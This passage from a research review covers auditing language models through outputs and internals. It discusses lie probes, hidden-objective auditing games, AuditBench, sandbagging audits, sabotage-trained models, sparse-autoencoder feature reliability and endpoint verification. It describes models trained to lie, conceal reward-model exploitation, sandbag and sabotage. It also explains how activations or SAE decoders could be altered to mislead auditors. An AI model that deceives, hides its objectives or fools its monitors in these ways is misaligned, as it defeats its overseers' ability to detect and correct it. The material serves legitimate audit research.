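| Llama 70B | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored higher (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without one (0.90). The scores without a hidden layer used log-probabilities as well as text. With text alone, 3,000 transcripts scored 0.86. The advantage of 100 transcripts with a hidden layer over 3,000 without one came mostly from Qwen. The two were level for Gemma, and the 3,000 transcripts scored higher for Mistral. An auditor refused access to hidden layers could therefore sometimes compensate with more data, but would have trouble knowing in advance for which models this works.

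One layer was nearly enough, as each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The probes also worked without the full activations. Goyal and colleagues had used a random projection to compress each one from at least 5,120 numbers to 256. As a check, they also fitted a simple linear classifier to one hidden layer's activations from 3,000 transcripts. It scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the compressed activations and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the full ones. A vendor unwilling to export full activations could offer compressed ones instead, and outsiders would lose little on this task.

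The results were much worse on kinds of lie that the probes had not trained on. With all the data and all the layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies were of three kinds:

- A user with a stated harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denies it.
- The same sort of user asks for the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different letter from the one it gives in a neutral setting.
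- The model describes its own character as the opposite of how it normally describes it.

On the multiple-choice lies, probes that could read every layer scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Probes given only text and log-probabilities scored slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.56. The best result on any new kind of lie was 0.87, for Qwen's denials of knowledge. But all the lies in that set are denials, so a probe can score well by detecting denials rather than lies. Among the denials alone, Qwen's score was 0.62, although only 47 of those replies were honest. Increasing the training data from 100 transcripts to 3,000 lowered scores on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when the probe could read hidden layers.

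Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were partly detecting the instruction to lie. They got the activations by replaying each transcript through the model with its system prompt included, so the activations could contain traces of the instruction even though the probe never saw its text. If so, part of the apparent benefit of access came from their test setup. The activations of a model that lies without such an instruction would not contain these traces.

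### Teams searching for a hidden objective

A probe for lies is useful only to an auditor who already suspects lying. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors who didn't know what they were looking for. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with it.

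According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that the successful teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the team limited to an API failed. This was one failure by one team, which lacked the training data as well as the internals, so the game can't show which of the two mattered more. The result is nevertheless often cited as evidence for white-box access.

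People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data solved the game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. However, Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

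In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the auditing game model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it, so outsiders can now study a copy. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these flaws, and finally to hide that it did so. The model almost never admitted this to an automated questioner, even when the questioner knew what it was hiding.

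Two less direct techniques did no better. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, and in the other, the model continues a passage that discusses the assistant in the third person. In the original game, the first revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero. The value of black-box methods therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly a model has learned to hide its flaws, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

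An SAE gave a more promising lead. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest features on the token marking the assistant's turn. One of them also fired wherever the model exploited a flaw, for example when it added a film recommendation or put a country's population in brackets. In the original Llama model, though, the same feature fires mainly on technical text, including chemistry. A researcher who knew the secret could see what the feature had come to track, but someone who saw only a label about technical text might well have passed over it. The replication didn't include a game with human teams, so nobody knows whether this feature would have helped them.

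### AuditBench and its thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* replaces the single model with 56, all variants of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that describe it.

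All 56 models then received one of two forms of concealment training. The weaker form taught the model to imitate replies that did not reveal what it was hiding. The stronger form also penalised replies that did. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that after the stronger training, models confessed in only about 1% to 2% of tests.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target as an ordinary user would in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts at each model in each set-up.

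| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Black-box techniques that the agent ran itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in conversation | 30.9% |
| The same black-box techniques, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The black-box techniques were text completion without a chat format, writing the user's message, and prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The white-box tools were steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict if the model stopped at that layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

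The white-box tools helped with some target models and hurt with others. With the weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents, and made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for the document-trained models and 3.8 points for the conversation-trained ones. The gains and losses roughly cancel out over the four groups.

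The comparison was uneven, which weakens it as evidence that access to internals isn't worth much. The black-box techniques did no better than plain chat until a helper model took over writing the prompts, so the gain came from the helper as much as from the techniques. Three of the five white-box tools (SAE, logit-lens and oracle) accepted no input and returned readings from the same 50 prompts every time. The agent therefore could not write its own sentence and look at the features, as a researcher using a typical feature interface can.

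The agent was also poor at using what it found. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. These were closely related to the cheating, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. A stronger agent might get more from the same evidence.

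Access to internals clearly helped in some cases. One of the document-trained models is sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when a conversation turns to particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 with the SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 when prefilling with the helper. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic staff. Writing the user's message with the helper worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

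That technique and text completion both require control over the tokens that mark whose turn it is, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't give users. Two of the three best "black-box" tools therefore require access that a vendor may not provide, even though they reveal nothing about the model's internals.

*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. In a separate game, described in the LessWrong post *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below their ability. After 160 person-hours of work with transcripts, prompting and probes for deception, they were more than 90% confident that each of the three normal models was sandbagging.

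### The experimenters held the weights

In all of these studies, the researchers who built the test also had the model itself. Goyal and colleagues ran the lie transcripts through the four language models on their own hardware. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues read activations from models they had trained themselves. The only false readings were the responses that Goyal and colleagues deliberately swapped. The results therefore measure the benefit of genuine access, but not how much of that benefit remains when a company with a stake in the outcome relays the readings.

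A vendor could defeat the lie probe by detecting each lie and returning activations from an honest reply instead. The activations for lies and honest replies would then look alike, and a larger probe or more transcripts would not help. The auditor could still use the text, which gave a score of 0.86 in the original test, but would lose whatever the hidden layer had added. There is no evidence that any vendor does this, and the vendor would first need to identify lies reliably, which is what the auditor is trying to do.

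Anthropic has run one such game on variants of its own frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three variants to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who helps audit Anthropic's models before release correctly sorted all five within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations run by an automated agent. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The test used only the models' behaviour, which suggests that outputs can be enough when a large model misbehaves openly. But these saboteurs had not been trained to evade an audit, and the auditor worked for the company and had its internal tools.

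Ordinary filtering is a more likely problem than forged activations, and *AuditBench* itself used a filter. The raw lists of features from its SAE tool, which used Goodfire's SAEs, were too long and noisy for the agent. The tool therefore discarded features that a model classified as only about syntax, along with positions in the text where the active features had no common theme. The researchers tuned this filter on a subset of the models whose secrets they knew, so that useful features would get through. A vendor filters for other reasons, and if its rules had removed political topics, the agent would probably have lost the features about AI regulation that led it to the answer in half of its attempts.

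## Experiments on whether features and steering do what their labels say

The features about AI regulation helped the *AuditBench* agent because their labels were roughly right. A label implies that the feature fires on a concept, and readers also tend to assume that turning the feature up will bring more of that concept into the output. A researcher could test both with a hosted tool that accepts any sentence and any edit. Experiments from 2026, all on open-weight models, show that a feature can pass one test and fail the other, and that the results depend on settings a hosted tool may not reveal.

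### Repeating Anthropic's results on Llama

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They took the feature labels from Neuronpedia, where OpenAI's o4-mini had written them.

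The experiments reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in English, and on coffee words in German and Japanese. It fired more strongly on test sentences that were more closely related to coffee. When prompted with "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos without steering, and about coffee with the feature turned up. Some of the more abstract features, such as one for regret and mourning, also behaved as their labels suggested.

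Other labels failed simple tests. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". With that feature turned down, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as about Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as about exposure to hazards fires on photographic exposure. Another, labelled as about climate change, is active on about 97% of tokens. A researcher could find most of these errors through a hosted tool by typing a few sentences chosen to prove the label wrong.

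Choosing between similar labels is harder. Layer 18 has five features about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. Only two of the five lists drew the strongest response from the feature they were written for. Three features in different layers share the exact label "references to coffee", but they activate on different words and steer the model differently.

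Steering worked best in the middle layers. Edits in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and edits in late layers did little. The results also depended on the strength of the edit. Turning up a tennis feature by 1 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and turning it up by 2 changed it to tennis. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was breaking down. Some features depended heavily on context. A feature labelled as being about wine and coffee fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.

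Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the failures are. They also generated every steered text with the same random seed. Because the model samples its words, a small change in steering can change which sport it names, and soccer may have appeared partly by chance. The findings about when features activate are more reliable, since measuring a feature's activation on a fixed sentence involves no sampling.

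The paper also describes steering strength in two ways. In the main text, the strength coefficient multiplies the feature's existing value, so a feature at zero would stay at zero. In the appendix, it multiplies the feature's direction, which would affect the model even where the feature was inactive. Users of a hosted tool need to know which method it uses.

A tool can also limit how strongly a researcher can steer a feature. In one of Anthropic's original experiments, Templeton and colleagues set a feature to five times its highest recorded value. The cap on edits in Goodfire's preview would have ruled out that experiment.

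### What a feature does when someone turns it up

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually test a label under too few conditions. Researchers commonly steer one feature at one typical strength. The paper's grid adds other strengths and compares steering the single feature with steering several features together and with steering along random directions of the same size.

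Their clearest case is a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model, with a label about disclaimers such as "as a language model". When they asked the model open-ended questions about its interests without steering, 97.2% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature down moderately reduced that to 61.1%, but it also raised the share of answers that spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed fluent and varied. A reader could predict fewer disclaimers from the label, but not the switch to "we".

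The result on Qwen3-1.7B is less clear. Strongly turning down a disclaimer feature cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 87.5% to 3.1%. Turning it up also cut the share, to 34.4% at a medium strength, where answers began to discuss contemplation and introspection. Only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, against 89 of 96 without steering, so the new topic may not reflect a second meaning of the feature. The usual automatic checks, which look for very short texts and for one word or character repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the 96. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance and found no further clean switch. The clean evidence therefore comes from one feature in one small model. It shows that a label can miss part of what a feature does, but gives little indication of how often this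 happens.

The grid also showed an effect of combining three Qwen features, which were about philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Turning down any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down all three, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and steps. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs across six prompts.

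To test whether any push of that size would have the same effect, they pushed the model equally hard in 50 random directions, and the codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 outputs. They also turned down five other sets of three features, chosen to give a push of the same size, and found no codes in 360 outputs. The failure therefore seems specific to the original three features. Researchers using a tool that allows only one edit at a time would have missed it.

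Random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so they measure the damage that any large push causes. This control mattered when Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for features that make a model express particular emotions, using five language models to judge the steered texts. One feature picked at random appeared to produce "confusion" in 6 of 7 texts, but the texts were just incoherent.

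Presa and de Oliveira also describe a feature whose label fits its vocabulary well but not its effect. The words its direction promotes most include "comedy" and "comedian", and a language model rated them 10 out of 10 for purity. Yet the judges classified the steered text as embarrassment in two of three trials.

Anthropic had already seen a similar gap in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ronge and colleagues point out that Templeton and colleagues found a feature's firing strength to be a much poorer predictor of the effect of removing it than a gradient-based estimate. The attribution ranking in Goodfire's preview was therefore probably more useful to a researcher looking for causes than Ember's ranking by strength.

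### Comparing features with simpler steering

Some researchers propose SAE features as precise safety controls, arguing that editing a few features changes the model less than cruder methods do. The usual alternative is dense steering, which moves the whole activation along one direction, often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested whether editing features is more efficient than dense steering in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They measured how often an intervention made a chat model comply coherently with harmful requests it normally refuses, for a given amount of change to its activations.

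On Gemma-2-9B, the features' initial advantage over dense steering came largely from where each method made its changes. The researchers first edited features in one layer but spread dense steering over all the model's layers. With the total change held equal, the features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful compliance. When the researchers applied dense steering at that one layer instead, the features produced 3, 6 and 29 points less harmful compliance than dense steering at three increasing sizes of change.

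On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, features kept a large lead over dense steering applied across all layers. The lead might disappear in the one-layer comparison on these models too, but Luo and colleagues didn't run it.

The results also depended on the scoring method. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, one automated judge counted 47.7% of the outputs at the strongest setting as harmful compliance. A second judge, which checked whether the text carried out the request, counted 0.8%. Switching off 1,600 random features in Gemma-2-9B cut its score on school mathematics problems from 0.70 to 0.38 but barely changed its score on a general-knowledge exam, so a steering study that used only the exam would have missed the damage.

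With a hosted tool that offers only feature edits, researchers could show that a feature changes the model's behaviour, but not that it does so better than a simple direction at the same layer. To compare the two, they would need to add their own direction and measure how far each edit moved the activation.

### Which features return after retraining

The earlier retraining studies suggested that a prominent feature would probably reappear in a new SAE, but there is a large exception. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied very large values that appear in a few components of the activations at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models they tested, these values caused 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations to lie along a single direction.

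An SAE can rebuild one direction in many ways. Suppose the large part of an activation is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) can supply it at strength 10. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also supply it, at strength 8.33 each, because their vertical parts cancel. So can the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), at strength 6.25 each. Different training seeds produce different sets of features. If a researcher removes one feature of a pair, the other's vertical part no longer cancels, and the model's predictions get much worse. The removed feature therefore looks very important, even though the SAE learned it only because of the seed used in that training run.

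Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several seeds on ten models. They ranked features by how much worse the language model predicted text without them, and counted a feature as shared if another SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. These are the percentages shared:

| Model | All features | 50 most important | 50 most important, dominant direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
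| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56 | 38 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

In five of the models, at most 13% of the features that seemed most important reappeared. Most of the top features did reappear in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weakest. The problem affects only the very top of the ranking, since the unstable features make up about 1% of the total. Across all features, importance and stability had a weak positive relationship.

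Retraining isn't always necessary. When features that point partly along the dominant direction were excluded from the ranking, the remaining top 50 had sharing rates of 77.5% to 96%. An outsider could exclude these features using the SAE's decoder and a sample of activations.

The type of SAE also matters. The ones in the table keep the 64 strongest features on each token, and their training does not penalise feature strength. When Delisle and Tan penalised total strength, 95% to 100% of the top 50 were shared in all eight models they tried. Anthropic used a penalty of this kind for its Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, so those SAEs are probably less affected. A researcher using a hosted tool would have to ask the vendor which type it had trained.

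### Settings that change the readings

Even with a fixed model and SAE, software settings can change the list of features. In the example at the start of this report, the activation was (3, 1), and the encoder gave feature A a strength of 2.5 and feature B a strength of 0.5. Three common settings would alter this:

- **Normalisation** rescales activations before they enter the encoder. If the SAE expects activations at half size, the correct input is (1.5, 0.5), which gives A = 1 and B = 0. A tool that skips this step would wrongly show B as active.
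- **A threshold** sets weak features to zero. With a threshold of 0.6, B disappears from the list and A stays at 2.5.
- **The decoder norm** is the length of a feature's direction. If B's direction were (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), adding four times that direction would move the activation by 8 instead of 4.

Luo and colleagues had trouble with the first two settings when using Llama Scope. Its files include a threshold and a normalisation step, but their version of the SAE software library applied neither automatically, and omitting either one produced meaningless features. An honest vendor could easily make the same mistake, and the interface would still return a plausible-looking list of labels.

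Normalisation also affects published quality scores. Delisle and Tan report that their Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Reproducing that direction well was enough for a near-perfect score. On the original activations, the share of variance that one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs missed outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the share it missed overall. On normalised activations, the ratio was only 1.03. A vendor that reports only the overall figure should therefore say whether it used original or normalised activations.

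Steering strengths are hard to compare when features have different decoder norms. Presa and de Oliveira found that every feature they used from Gemma Scope had a norm of exactly 1, while those from Llama Scope ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. A tool that multiplies each direction by a chosen strength would, at the same setting, shift the model's activations about 2.5 times as far with the largest-norm Llama feature as with the smallest.

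Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite norms as the main reason they needed strengths of 200 to 1,200 on Gemma but only 8 to 14 on Llama. Norms can't be the main reason, because they differ by a factor of only about two and the steering formula divides them out anyway. The size of the activations is a better explanation. At the layers they steered, the average activation had a length of about 772 in a smaller Gemma model and 35 in Llama. A strength of 10 is therefore a large push in Llama and almost nothing in Gemma, so studies should report strength as a share of the activation's length.

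An altered decoder can also change the model's behaviour without changing the features displayed for any given activation. The tool displays the feature strengths z = E(h) that the encoder computes from an activation h, but the model continues from the decoder's output, h′ = D(z). Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on three open-weight models in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, and several standard measures of SAE quality changed relatively little.

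An altered decoder can affect the model's output only if the tool feeds the decoder's output, D(z), back into the model. A tool that only reads features doesn't do this. Many tools that do also add back the SAE's error, h − D(z), where h is the original activation. An unedited run then continues from D(z) + (h − D(z)) = h, whatever the decoder does. With these tools, an altered decoder would affect the output only when someone edited a feature.

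A researcher can partly check for this by running the same prompts with and without the SAE, making no edits. If the tool adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, the outputs should match. If it doesn't, they may differ somewhat even when the SAE hasn't been tampered with. The check covers only the prompts tried, and Ahlers and colleagues also produced a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular cue. To confirm that the vendor runs the published SAE file at all, a researcher would need some form of attestation.

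### Testing a closed model's findings on another model

Outsiders can't rerun most work on the internals of closed models, so they try the same methods on open models. Ronge and colleagues justify this by assuming that models with similar architectures, trained on similar tasks and data, learn similar features, an idea known as universality. How much a replication shows about the closed model depends on whether that assumption holds for the finding in question.

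In a recent example, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied what Claude represents internally but doesn't write. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. It finds these directions by measuring how small changes to the activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. The calculation needs gradients, which hosted feature tools don't normally provide.

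*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains the method with a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens finds "spider" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 although the word is not in the question. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a wider test, swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

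The article also reports a test of the lens's reading, but not of the swap, on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B with a similar prompt. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens, which skips the correction for later layers, didn't show "spider" until after layer 26.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. He reported this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic had invited. Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate steps in a form the lens can partly read. He was less sure about the finer details and thought some might not carry over between models.

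Nanda found one difference between Qwen and Claude on questions with a hidden step, such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" In Claude's middle layers, swapping the hidden step, "France", changed the answer much more often than swapping the answer itself, "Paris", which suggests that Claude works out the country first and then looks up its capital. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. That fits a simpler explanation, in which "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, but Qwen may also handle those prompts differently from Claude.

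Nanda's success makes it much less likely that the effect is peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's software. But it can't confirm what Anthropic read in Claude on a particular prompt, or that swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Only someone with access to Claude can check those results, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for them.

A failed replication is harder to interpret. The original might be wrong, but the other model might also lack the feature, the SAE might be worse, or the software might have skipped a normalisation step. Ronge and colleagues' "coff" feature therefore doesn't show whether Claude 3 Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge feature. It does count against the broader claim that automatic labels are reliable enough to use unchecked, because that claim is about the method and should hold for any ordinary model.

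### Controls for a study of features and steering

Someone planning a study through a hosted tool can compare the controls it needs with what the tool allows:

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What the tool has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences chosen to break the label | A feature that tracks letters or one phrase | Readings for any feature on any text |
| Several strengths, up and down | An effect found at one lucky setting | Edits without a low cap |
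| Random directions of the same size | Damage that any large push would cause | Adding a direction of the researcher's own |
| Matched strength at the same layer | A method that wins only because it pushes harder | Activation lengths, decoder norms and dense steering |
| Held-out prompts and several random seeds | A result that depends on the wording or on luck | Enough queries, and control over sampling |
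| Checks for repetition and a second judge | Broken text that scores as a change in meaning | Full outputs |
| A second SAE | A feature that exists in only one training run | Another SAE, or the activations to train one |
| The SAE inserted without edits | A change caused by the tool | Runs with and without the SAE |

Held-out prompts matter most when a researcher has searched for the best setting. Presa and de Oliveira found that a feature for envy and another for craving produced the intended emotion in 5 or 6 of 10 texts at strength 12, and in 8 of 10 at strength 16. They would have undervalued both features if they had tested only strength 12. But the best strength will score somewhat too high on the texts used to choose it, so the final score should come from new texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen retested the Qwen disclaimer feature on eight new prompts. Steering in either direction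 again reduced disclaimers, although they had appeared in only 23% of the unsteered answers.

If a tool doesn't accept random directions, researchers can edit randomly chosen features instead, provided that the tool gives access to features outside its search results. It is harder to work around a tool that doesn't let researchers match the strengths of different edits. The vendor could make matching possible without releasing any weights by accepting a direction from the researcher and returning the activation's length before and after each edit.

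## Measurements of live model APIs: which model answers, and for how long

A well-controlled study of features also needs the interface to run the model it names, and to keep running it long enough for someone else to repeat the work. Researchers have measured both on live services, nearly always using text because most services return nothing else. These text measurements can reveal a changed or substituted model, but not a wrong feature reading.

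### The same questions through an API and a chat product

Companies usually offer a model through several channels, such as an API for developers and a chat website for everyone else. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) checked whether scores from one channel hold for the other by sending the same questions through both. It tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of its nine benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three covered social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability.

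To make the comparison fair, the researchers opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and asked each question in a new chat. They turned off web search and other tools for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini has no switch to turn off web search, so they told it not to search. Because a company could update its model between two measurements, their software waited until every browser and API session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. They ran every question five times per channel.

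All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the chat product, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. The gaps on individual tests varied far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on the sycophancy test through the API, while GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better on the bias test in ChatGPT (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%). Differences in opposite directions partly cancel, so the 3.4-point average understates how far off a single score is likely to be. For the five systems in a follow-up test, the average difference regardless of direction was 6.5 points.

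The channel also affected which system did better. GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant on the bias test through the API but worse in ChatGPT. Over the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52 (1 would mean the same order). It was 0.96 on the factual benchmark, where the systems' scores were far apart, and 0.11 on a general-knowledge exam where they all scored between about 92% and 96%.

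In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues tried to recreate the chat products by changing the API's settings. Chat products add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to each conversation, and versions of these prompts circulate online. Adding them to the API made its answers vary between runs about as much as the chat products' answers did, but reduced the difference in accuracy only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings had no measurable effect on accuracy in any of eight trials, and changing how much the model reasoned had an effect in one of eight.

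The study's main limit is that only the companies know whether the API and the chat product ran the same checkpoint. Wang and colleagues matched them by name and documentation. Some API names included a date, but a name such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" can refer to different versions at different times. If a chat product ran another version, part of the gap came from the model rather than the software around it. This makes the gap hard to explain, but the API score is a poor guide to the product either way.

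A hosted feature tool would be a third channel with the same problem. The vendor trains an SAE on one checkpoint's activations, so even a correct reading may not describe the model in the chat product.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

If a model's weights are open, a researcher can run a trusted copy and compare it with an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test:

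1. Choose some prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the endpoint, with the same settings.
3. Compare continuations of the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Take the average count for pairs within the trusted sample, add the average for pairs within the endpoint's sample, and subtract twice the average for pairs with one continuation from each.
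5. Repeat the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the trusted copy, which shows how large the result gets by chance. If the endpoint's result is larger than 95% of these, conclude that the endpoint differs.

Suppose the trusted copy continues a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint continues it with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each sample, the two continuations match at two positions. The four pairs that take one continuation from each sample match at 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both samples came from the same model, the result would average zero over many repetitions.

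Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they made themselves. These included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that a provider can recognise its own text later. With ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

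They then tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's released weights, even though the researchers accepted both full and half precision as genuine and allowed only a 1% rate of false alarms per test. Some differences were large; Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that would change the model's output. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together.ai, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers say they shared nothing with the company before publishing.

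A rejection shows that the endpoint's text differs by more than chance would explain. The cause could be a cheaper number format, a watermark, a wrong default setting or another model altogether. A pass is also weak evidence, because a test may catch a typical change only 77% of the time. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, adds that tests of this kind check outputs against a model's overall distribution, without fixing the random seed used in sampling. They can therefore support a claim about how an endpoint behaves on average, but they can't verify a feature reading, which comes from one computation on one text.

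The same approach works for choices other than words. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to AI agents by comparing how often two endpoints pick each tool in the same situation. If the reference endpoint picks web search 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and the suspect endpoint picks each tool half the time, the squared differences add up to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

### Checking resellers of closed models

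Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare two endpoints that claim to serve it. Many customers use closed models through relays, which are companies that resell access. A relay can save money by quietly sending requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks relays against the official API by asking about obscure facts.

Most models agree on well-known facts, and on very obscure ones a model's answer changes from one attempt to the next. Between these extremes are facts on which a model gives the same answer every time while other models often give different ones. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the model repeats it. The audit has three stages:

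1. The auditor asks the official model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, and keeps the ones it answers consistently under different settings. One of the questions for GPT-5.4 was the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, with a stored answer of 126°C. By default, the auditor also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.
2. The auditor asks the official model all the questions again and counts how often it departs from its stored answers. From this count the auditor calculates p₀, a cautious upper limit on the official model's rate of disagreement with itself.
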